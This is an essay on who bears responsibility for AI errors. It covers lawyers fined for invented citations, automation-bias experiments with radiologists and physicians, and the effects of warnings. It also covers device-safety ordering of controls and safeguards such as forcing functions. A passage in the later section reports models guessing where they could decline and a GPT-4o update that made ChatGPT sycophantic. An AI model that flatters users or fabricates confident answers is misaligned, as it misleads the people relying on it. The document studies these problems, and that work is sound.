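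Money has had mixed effects. In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), people under greater financial pressure used AI advice more appropriately and rejected wrong advice more often, but the small bonus in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment did not help. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, notes that there is little research on accountability in work with automation. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, an experiment that runs until December 2027, addresses this gap. It asks participants to forecast demand for a product and varies whether they are accountable for the AI's errors.

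### Lawyers and invented citations

Users are most clearly at fault when a lawyer files a brief that cites court decisions an AI tool made up. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a New York federal judge decided in June 2023. The fabricated cases came from ChatGPT, and one of the lawyers had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. The judge saw nothing improper in using AI for research, but he fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 because they had not properly checked the cases and had stood by them after others questioned whether they existed.

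Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Willison (2025) counted 116 cases in it on 25 May 2025. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* lists 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October, together about 40% of the American total. Most of the others involve people representing themselves. Law360 Canada (2026) found a similar rise in Canada, from seven decisions in 2024 to 80 in 2025.

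These citations were easy to check. A lawyer who types a citation into a legal database learns within a minute or so whether the case exists, so thirty citations might take half an hour. The check needs no expertise in how language models work. The lawyer should be opening the decisions anyway, because the brief describes them to the court.

Under American federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. Florida has made this more explicit with a rule that filings must verify that the cited authorities exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The duty covers every citation, so a lawyer does not have to guess which ones look suspicious. It also applies when the lawyer uses specialist legal research tools, which hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in research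 cited by UNC Law Library. Courts rightly treat false citations as failures of professional verification and not as excusable tool errors, a practice noted in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026).

Judges take account of how much chance a lawyer had to check a filing. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case from November 2026 in which a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

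Other errors take longer to find. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that in September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose filing contained police testimony that ChatGPT had invented. Finding that error means going through the trial record. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who cited real decisions but attributed invented quotations to them. When he learned of the problem, he removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 himself. It did not penalise the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Catching his error would have required reading the decisions, which is slower than searching for their names but still ordinary legal work.

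Penalties can be much heavier. Law360 reports that in October 2026 a New York federal judge, who had already imposed sanctions that ended the case, ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. Yet Pfefferkorn notes that the problem has persisted despite courts' standing orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Willison had expected the *Mata* story to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake.

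The count could rise even if lawyers were checking a larger share of their briefs, because more lawyers use AI each year and courts and opponents now look for invented cases. The rise therefore does not prove that sanctions fail to deter. But hundreds of trained professionals filed false citations even though they could have checked them easily, had a clear duty to do so and faced well-publicised penalties. Relying on users to check can therefore be unwise, even when it is entirely fair to require it.

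### Why a reliable tool is hard to watch

Citations are unusually easy to check. More often, the user has to notice an occasional mistake among many outputs that are fine. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are bad at this. Designers automate a task because operators make mistakes, and then ask the same operators to watch for the automation's mistakes. Even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators who no longer do the work by hand also lose the skills they would need to take over. If the computer makes better decisions than a person can, the operator has no good way to tell when one is wrong.

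*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), on delegating work to AI agents, cites Bainbridge alongside Ben Green's argument that policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms produce rubber stamps in practice. Reading a summary is more active than watching a dial, but a rare error creates much the same difficulty. Suppose a check takes ten minutes, 2% of outputs contain a serious error, and the user spots 80% of the errors in the outputs she checks. The time she spends for each error she catches is:

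time per check ÷ (error rate × share of errors spotted) = 10 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8) = 625 minutes

She has to check outputs for more than ten hours to find one error. If the designer makes the tool ten times more accurate, she has to check for more than a hundred. The improvement is good for the people the outputs affect, but she finds errors even less often, and each clean result gives her another reason to expect the next one to be clean.

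People may not notice that their attention has slipped. In the experiment by Skitka described earlier, students with an automated aid missed far more of the events that it failed to announce than students who had only the gauges, yet they reported putting in just as much effort. Most also knew that the aid could fail, since only three of the 40 described it as completely reliable. Telling users to try harder is therefore of little use when they already believe they are trying.

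### Experienced readers and trained physicians

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experts resist wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms each and grade them on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

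| Readers | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. These percentages are weak evidence about clinics today, because no real AI was involved, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The table also compares good advice with bad advice rather than with no advice, so part of each gap may be because correct suggestions helped.

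Readers can be poor at catching a tool's errors and still do better with the tool than without it. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for standard reading, with no loss of specificity. But in a small eye-tracking study of examinations in which the AI had missed a cancer, ten British breast-screening readers had a median detection rate of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's output.

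Training might be enough where experience is not. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, look at recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

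The researchers randomly gave 22 of the physicians ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

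Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice in half their cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. These differences understate the effect of flawed advice because the second group's results include cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on cases with sound advice, the second group scored only about 62% on cases with flawed advice.

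The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians reliable at catching errors. The course may still have helped. As Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done worse. There was also no group working without ChatGPT, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

The lower scores may reflect the ordinary effect of bad information rather than any special deference to AI. Another experiment in Sánchez's review supports this reading: the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Blanket scepticism towards AI is the wrong goal, because a physician who distrusts every recommendation will reject the good ones, which are the majority in most real settings.

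None of this strengthens the case for relying on users to be vigilant. People do not usually blame a doctor for believing a laboratory report that gave the wrong potassium level, because they expect the laboratory to get it right. A diagnosis from ChatGPT is different because it is an opinion, and weighing opinions is part of a doctor's job. But if plausible bad information misleads trained doctors whatever its source, a general instruction to be careful with AI will not prevent many errors. Doctors need help telling which recommendations to doubt. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians scored higher when each recommendation came with a signal of its likely accuracy.

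### What general warnings achieve

The easiest way to try to make users vigilant is to tell them that the tool can be wrong. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the familiar wording on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. Half of them also saw a prominent message: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

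Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. They were already giving the advice about half as much weight as people gave advice in earlier research, so a warning had little room to lower it. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, with features of both diagnoses, so the trial measured whether a warning makes students defer less, not whether it helps them catch a mistake.

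Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, came closer to measuring the second. Their 400 online participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone first, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify the information.

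The researchers divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. Someone who follows 80% of good advice and 40% of bad advice scores 2. If a reminder halves both rates, to 40% and 20%, the score is still 2, because the person has become more sceptical without getting better at telling good advice from bad. The reminder raised this score on the logic questions but not on estimating the beans in jars, possibly because a reader can work back through an argument to find the flaw but can't count beans hidden behind other beans. Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears every time.

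Other evidence also supports warnings. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of chatbot answers, some of which contained invented details. A line saying that responses might be inaccurate lowered ratings of the false answers without significantly lowering ratings of the true ones. The effect was small, and asking people to rate accuracy already puts them on their guard, which an ordinary task does not. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that warnings can make people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. In one experiment, the researchers told participants what percentage of the system's recommendations were wrong, which is much more informative than saying that it can make mistakes.

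Blanchard and colleagues, reviewing this research, conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it, because a warning can produce doubt without the other two. One intervention they describe made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the particular falsehoods they read. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising, and have improved both error detection and appropriate reliance in three kinds of task. A warning that "summaries often omit a second arrest" is more useful to a caseworker than one that "summaries may contain errors".

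### When the demand is fair

A user can fairly be required to catch an error only if the error is detectable, the user has the time and resources to check, and the user knows when to check. Invented citations met all three conditions, so the courts' severity is reasonable. Errors made by other AI tools meet them much less often, even when the user is equally well trained.

Whether a user can detect an error depends on their expertise and the information available to them. A caseworker without the transcript can't tell that an arrest is missing, however careful she is. Most participants in the emissions experiment could not find a misapplied accounting rule, even though the rules were on the screen. An employer can fairly ask a very experienced radiologist to catch some errors that it can't fairly ask a trainee to catch, though Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest that it should not rely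 on either to catch them.

Checking is practical when it takes less effort than the task is worth and the user has time for it. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can easily inspect a spot that an AI system has marked on an image, whereas checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is a hypothesis, but it fits other findings, such as the report in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that users defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. People are thus likely to check least when checking takes the most effort, and it is hard to blame this on laziness if their employer allows only a few minutes for each case.

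General warnings do not meet the condition that the user knows when to check. A user can meet it by checking everything, as lawyers must with citations, but only where each check is quick. Otherwise she needs some sign that a particular output deserves a closer look, and a summary that omits an arrest reads as smoothly as a complete one. If she can be safe only by reading every transcript in full, a manager who introduced the tool to save time cannot reasonably expect her to be both safe and quick.

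A user who could not have caught an error may still be to blame for using the tool at all. Suppose a tax adviser asks a chatbot about foreign law she doesn't know and passes its wrong answer on to a client. She knew she couldn't check the answer, and she was free to send the client to someone who could. A caseworker whose ministry requires her to work from AI summaries does not have that choice.

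## The case for building safeguards into the tool

A caseworker who has to use AI summaries and has no time to read transcripts cannot protect applicants by trying harder, so someone else has to change the tool or the job. Manufacturers of medical devices have long faced the same problem, because a tired nurse will sometimes misread an infusion pump however well her hospital trained her. Their safety standard ranks the measures they should try, with warnings and training last.

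### The order of controls

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, lists three ways to control a risk. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from Britain's national standards body, BSI, explains the order in which to try them. A manufacturer should first try to make the design inherently safe, so that the dangerous situation cannot arise. If that is impossible, it should add protective measures such as covers, barriers and alarms. If these do not reduce the risk enough, it should give users warnings, instructions and training.

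The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends the same order for mistakes people make when using a device. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) gives the example of a connector that does not fit the wrong component, so nobody has to remember which tube goes where. A low-battery alert is a protective measure. The battery can still run down, but the user finds out in time. FDA ranks information, such as a caution in the manual, last because users have to remember it or look it up, the manual may not be at hand, and people forget their training.

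Manufacturers must also check that a safeguard does not create a new risk. According to BSI, if the remaining risk is unacceptable and outweighs the benefits, they must change the device, restrict its intended use or abandon it.

### From "user error" to "use error"

Manufacturers will follow this order only if they believe they can control mistakes in use. In a 1995 editorial, the biomedical engineer William Hyman proposed replacing the term "user error", which presumes the user is at fault, with "use error". The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, adopted the new term. In its usability standard for medical devices, IEC (2020) describes use errors caused by poor usability as a growing concern.

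The FDA defines use error as an action or omission by the user that the manufacturer did not expect, that led to a result the user did not expect, and that did or could cause harm. Device failure must not be the only cause. The definition does not mention carelessness. Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device rules, gives the example of a user who enters a laboratory value in the wrong unit. Under an earlier edition of the IEC standard, people often argued over whether such a user had failed to look or had not known the difference. A manufacturer can prevent the mistake without settling that argument, for example by making the device reject implausible values.

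The wrongful asylum refusal is a use error in this sense if the tool's designer expected the caseworker to open the transcript. The faulty summary led to the refusal only because she did not check it against the transcript. An investigator who calls this a use error starts by asking why she didn't, and soon finds that the summary had no links to the transcript.

The IEC uses the term "abnormal use" for deliberate violations of normal use that the manufacturer could not reasonably control through interface design. Its examples are sabotage, recklessness and deliberate disregard of safety information. Not every user who skips a recommended check belongs in this category, because the FDA's list of hazards includes bad habits that the manufacturer anticipated and could have addressed. If most users skip a check, the designer should treat skipping it as normal.

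### What the order means for an AI tool

Inherently safe design is difficult with a language model, because the model can give a false or incomplete answer to almost any request. Designers can still rule out particular errors by using ordinary software for part of the work. For example, if that software inserts a legal research tool's citations from a database of real decisions, the tool cannot cite a case that does not exist, though it may still misdescribe a real one. The table shows how a designer could apply each level to two tools.

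| Level | Asylum interviews | Legal research |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | The tool produces an index to the full transcript instead of a summary | Software inserts citations only from a database of real decisions |
| Protective measure | The screen marks pages of the transcript that the summary does not cover | The tool flags any quotation that does not match the text of the decision |
| Information | A notice states that summaries can omit events | A notice states that citations may be false |

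A message on a screen can protect users or merely inform them. The low-battery alert appears only when the battery is low, so the user knows when to act. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appears whether or not the answer contains a mistake, so it is more like a caution in a manual. A mark beside an uncovered page of the transcript works like the battery alert.

FDA gives automating tasks that people often get wrong as an example of safe design, but automation also creates the errors at issue here. *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, a policy statement by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, cites more than 40 years of research showing that automated systems often introduce new kinds of error, because designers expect people to make up for the systems' limits. A designer who automates a task to prevent one set of errors therefore has to apply the order of controls again to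 any new errors the automation introduces.

An asylum tool is not a medical device, so ISO 14971 does not apply to it. Even in medicine, the guidance for AI is incomplete. ISO (2026) published a specification in June 2026 on applying the standard to machine learning, but excluded devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) praises the specification's table of hazards, which includes overtrust, but criticises the exclusion. Language models fit the specification's definition of machine learning, and manufacturers will have to decide which devices it covers and which it excludes.

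NSF also notes that the specification assumes a model with a limited range of outputs and a correct answer to compare them with. A summary has no single correct version, so it is harder to set a pass mark for omissions. This does not change the order of safeguards, because a link to the source protects users better than a warning however omissions are counted.

### Guessing and flattery as design choices

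Designers also have some control over how many errors reach users. A model that lacks the information to answer a question can decline or guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and measures how often they guess on the ones they cannot answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). It reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

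These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. It guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, or about 18, and declines to answer the other 12. Another model answers only 50 correctly, but it guesses wrongly on just 4% of the rest, or two, and declines 48. A user who can easily check the answers may prefer the first model, but one who can't is much safer with the second.

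The spread does not prove that every developer could reach 4% immediately, because the firm ran the models at different effort settings and a model can decline sensibly only if it can identify the questions it can't answer reliably. But developers influence how readily a model guesses through what they reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Developers who train models to do well on such tests are therefore teaching them to guess.

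Suppose that a test instead deducts k points for a wrong answer. If a model's guess has probability p of being right, its expected score from guessing is:

p − k(1 − p)

When the penalty for a wrong answer, k, is 0, guessing always gives the model a better expected score than not answering. When k is 3, guessing is better only if the guess has more than a 75% chance of being right. A developer who chooses the penalty is in effect choosing how confident the model should be before it answers.

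Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* cites research showing that raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct, and that training on ratings can make models more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. Sycophancy is particularly hard to guard against, because a user whose mistaken belief has just been confirmed has little reason to check it.

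In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The usual tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no pre-release test for sycophancy, released the update anyway.

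ChatGPT's flattery was an unintended result of OpenAI's design choices. The company chose the reward and the tests and decided to release the update, and users had no say in any of this. OpenAI could also reverse the update for everyone within days, while no training course could have made every ChatGPT user resistant to flattery in that time.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for holding designers responsible for safeguards rests on four premises:

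1. Some of the errors that people make with an AI tool are foreseeable.
2. The designer can reduce those errors for all users at once.
3. Users' attention is limited and uneven.
4. Whoever can foresee a harm and cheaply prevent it should do so.

If these are true, designers should build in safeguards against the errors that they can foresee and cheaply prevent.

Mistakes are hardest to foresee with general-purpose tools. An infusion pump has one purpose, but people use the same chatbot to write software and to decide whether to end a marriage. The chatbot's developer cannot list every use, let alone every mistake. For some uses, such as relationship advice, there may be no agreed right answer against which to judge an error. As the Johner Institute notes, the IEC standard itself acknowledges that no standard can address unforeseeable actions.

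But the kinds of failure are much easier to foresee than the uses. Language models invent facts, leave things out and agree too readily, whatever the subject. Designers can also foresee more if they look harder. According to the FDA, many use errors cannot be anticipated until someone simulates the device's use and watches what happens, and its list of hazards includes uses that the manufacturer "could have anticipated but did not consider". A designer who has never watched anyone use the tool therefore has a weak excuse for failing to foresee errors. The difficulty of foreseeing uses still limits what one can ask of the developer of a general-purpose model, but it does not excuse the maker of a tool for summarising asylum interviews, who knows what caseworkers will do with it.

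When designers change a tool for everyone, they also affect people who did not need the change, and their mistakes spread as widely as their improvements. Safeguards can be paternalistic, restricting competent adults for their own good. A mathematician looking for ideas, for example, may want a model to guess freely, since she will test each guess anyway. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that no single default could suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

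This objection has force when users risk only their own interests and the safeguard takes away something they want, such as an answer. It is much weaker in the asylum case, where the safeguard protects the applicant from the caseworker's error and so isn't paternalistic towards the caseworker. Many safeguards don't restrict anyone. A caseworker who doesn't need a link to the transcript, for example, can ignore it. Designers can also let users change a setting, so that the mathematician gets her guesses while the default protects people who wouldn't know to ask for a safeguard.

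There is strong evidence that users' attention is limited and uneven. The HFES statement suggests a further reason to build safeguards into the tool: people tend to start from the AI's recommendation and then look for information for or against it. Even attentive users therefore do not provide an independent second opinion.

Users who feel protected by safeguards may, however, become less attentive. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers responded to mandatory safety features by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives saved. But Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that seat belts reduced deaths and found no significant sign that drivers who wore them became more reckless. Drivers have an unusually strong interest in not crashing,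 though. A caseworker under pressure to close files may be quicker to relax, particularly when someone else suffers the consequences.

The principle that whoever can easily prevent a harm should do so is hard to reject, but that party is not always the designer. A lawyer can check a citation in about a minute, while the developer of a general chatbot would have to connect it to legal databases in many countries. A company that sells a legal research tool is better placed than the lawyer to prevent the error, because it already has the database and can build the check once, whereas lawyers must check every citation in every brief.

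*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk over three rounds. The experts judged users and the public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, the most responsible for addressing them. The survey defined responsibility by who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. The result summarises opinions about 24 risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, so it only indirectly supports a claim about overlooked arrests and invented citations.

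The survey also points to a practical weakness in the argument, because the party that ought to prevent a harm may have little incentive to do so if others suffer it. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a companion study of corporate documents, found that only 6% of the world's 100 largest listed companies publicly acknowledged overreliance and unsafe use as a risk, compared with 41% for discrimination. A company may be working on a risk that it does not mention, and the sample excluded several leading AI developers because they were not listed. Still, the low figure gives little reason to assume that companies will act on the argument unprompted.

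HFES goes further than the premises support when it says that developers should be liable for how their systems perform, and that it is inappropriate to hold users accountable when they often have a limited understanding of what a system can do. Limited understanding does not excuse a lawyer who skipped a one-minute check. HFES made the same recommendation to the US government in 2025, in *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership*.

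### How much users would have to relax

Whether relaxed users would cancel out a safeguard depends on how much they relax and how many errors the safeguard prevents. The following example uses invented numbers. A tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and users catch 40% of the wrong ones. The number of errors that pass is:

wrong outputs × (1 − share that users catch) = 50 × 0.6 = 30

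An organisation could train users to catch more errors, or the designer could halve the number that the tool makes.

| Situation | Wrong outputs | Share users catch | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 40% | 30 |
| Users catch more | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| The tool makes half as many errors | 25 | 40% | 15 |
| The tool makes half as many errors and users relax | 25 | 20% | 20 |

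If users relax and catch only half the share of errors they used to, the better tool is no more effective than the training. It would still improve on the starting point even if users stopped checking altogether, because only 25 errors could pass. In general, a safeguard cannot make things worse if it removes at least as large a share of errors as users were catching before.

Small improvements are riskier. If the designer removes only five of the 50 errors, and users then catch less than a third of the remaining 45, more than 30 will go uncaught. A designer who presents a small improvement as a breakthrough could therefore do harm by making users trust the tool more than the improvement justifies.

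The benefit also depends on which errors the designer removes. The example assumes that users find the remaining errors as easy to catch as the removed ones. If the designer instead removes all 20 errors that users were already catching and only five of the others, the tool still makes half as many errors, but 25 get past users instead of 15. In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, participants caught most typing mistakes but missed most misapplied rules. Preventing ten misapplied rules therefore does much more good than preventing ten typing mistakes, although designers can report the same gain in accuracy for either.

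The table leaves out correct outputs that users reject. If users catch 60% of errors only because they have become more suspicious of every output, they may also reject more of the 950 correct ones. Rejecting another 5% of these would mean losing about 48 good outputs to stop ten bad ones. Making the tool more accurate does not cause this problem, but some safeguards do, because they flag correct outputs as errors.

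### Model developers and product makers

The designer of an AI tool is often two companies with different powers. The company that develops the model decides what to reward in training, so it has the most influence over how readily the model guesses, flatters or sounds certain. It can also publish how often the model fails and on which tasks. The company that builds a product around the model decides which tasks to offer, which documents the model receives, what to leave to ordinary software, and what users see on the screen. Some companies do both, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT.

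Neither a model's developer nor the maker of a product that uses the model can fully make up for the other's failures. In their study of companies, Saeri and colleagues give the example of a hospital that diagnoses skin cancer with a model that is less accurate for darker skin. The hospital controls how it uses the model but did not train it. A product maker that did not train its model can't make it accurate by redesigning the screen, but it can choose another model or restrict the tool to patients for whom it works well, much as ISO 14971 allows a manufacturer to restrict a device's intended use.

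A product maker can also undo the developer's work. A model may express doubt when it is unsure, but users won't see that doubt if the product maker has instructed the model to give short answers without caveats, or if the screen shows only a bare label, as in Gitau's plasma-cell example. In turn, a product maker who wants to show users how certain the model is needs a trustworthy figure from the developer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* notes that such figures are harder to compute reliably for language models than for older systems that predict a single label.

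Product makers are usually best placed to find out what users do with the tool, because they know who those users are. The FDA recommends testing the finished design on at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, excluding the manufacturer's employees, in realistic conditions and without coaching. The test should reveal no use errors that could cause serious harm and that a design change could prevent. For AI in safety-critical work, HFES would also require designers to show that people can detect the system's failures in time, allowing for lapses of attention. The experiment with faulty summaries described earlier would test this for the asylum tool, provided caseworkers had to meet their usual targets.

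A test with 15 participants finds common problems more reliably than rare ones. If one user in ten makes a particular mistake, the chance that at least one participant makes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. If only one user in fifty makes it, the chance falls to about 26%. A product maker will therefore have to look for rarer mistakes after release, in records of how people use the tool.

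## What built-in safeguards achieve and what they cost

Once a product maker knows which mistakes users make, it can change what it shows them and when. Researchers have tried making users answer before they see the AI's advice, explaining the advice, linking it to sources, marking its uncertain passages and rating its likely accuracy. Like reminders to verify, these safeguards succeed if users reject more wrong answers while still accepting the right ones.

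### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Doctors sometimes use a checklist, or pause to rule out an alternative, to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions because they push people to think analytically at the moment they decide. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI tools. They suspected that people form a general impression of whether to follow a tool and rarely weigh each suggestion on its merits.

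The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a lower-carbohydrate replacement that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three meals out of four. In the simple designs, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they either made a choice before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

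| Design | When the AI was wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced the share of participants who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. But people who had no AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong, and forcing did not improve results overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants chose correctly about 72% of the time with the simple designs and 67% with the forcing designs, a loss that roughly offset the gain on wrong suggestions.

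If that five-point loss is real, and accepting a bad suggestion matters as much as rejecting a good one, forcing improves accuracy only when the tool is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. This estimate is rough, and accepting a bad suggestion is often worse. Still, a designer can't assume that forcing will help users of a tool that is nearly always right.

None of the three forcing designs did significantly better than the others, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than the other two. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on answering first. In that study, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed a wider range of skin conditions. Some participants answered before they saw the AI's suggestion,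 and others saw it from the start. Everyone answered twice, so that both orders took the same effort. When the AI was wrong, both the public and the physicians did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about the research, adds that physicians deferred particularly strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

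Forcing does not always work, and it may help least the users who need it most. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly with participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues saw a similar pattern. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoyed such thinking, but only from 3% to 6% among the others, an increase that could be due to chance.

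Answering before seeing the AI's opinion also takes time. A radiologist has to do a full reading of the scan, and a caseworker would have to read the whole transcript.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter safeguard in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants used an AI that produced a plan and a draft for a writing task. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered short questions about the plan's assumptions, others considered how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not add to mental effort. The researchers warn that combining the two sets of questions may be ineffective or even harmful, so designers should not assume that more questions are better.

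### Explanations

An explanation should let users spot faulty reasoning and reject the answer that rests on it. This works only if users evaluate the explanation, and many instead treat its mere presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

Xu and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the AI's verdict on a mole. The table shows how many percentage points the public's accuracy changed with the AI's help.

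| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the relevant areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The language model's explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. One explanation for a mistaken melanoma verdict was that the two halves of the mole did not match, which sounds convincing to someone who doesn't know how much asymmetry is normal. The explanations also produced the largest gain in overall accuracy, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the verdict alone, because the AI was right about ten of every twelve images. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore choose the version that misled people most when the AI was wrong.

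The physicians, by contrast, resisted wrong advice well. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they did best when shown only the prediction, without an explanation. They could compare an explanation with what they already knew, whereas members of the public had little else to rely on. The two groups did different tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable, but medical students who did the physicians' task deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did.

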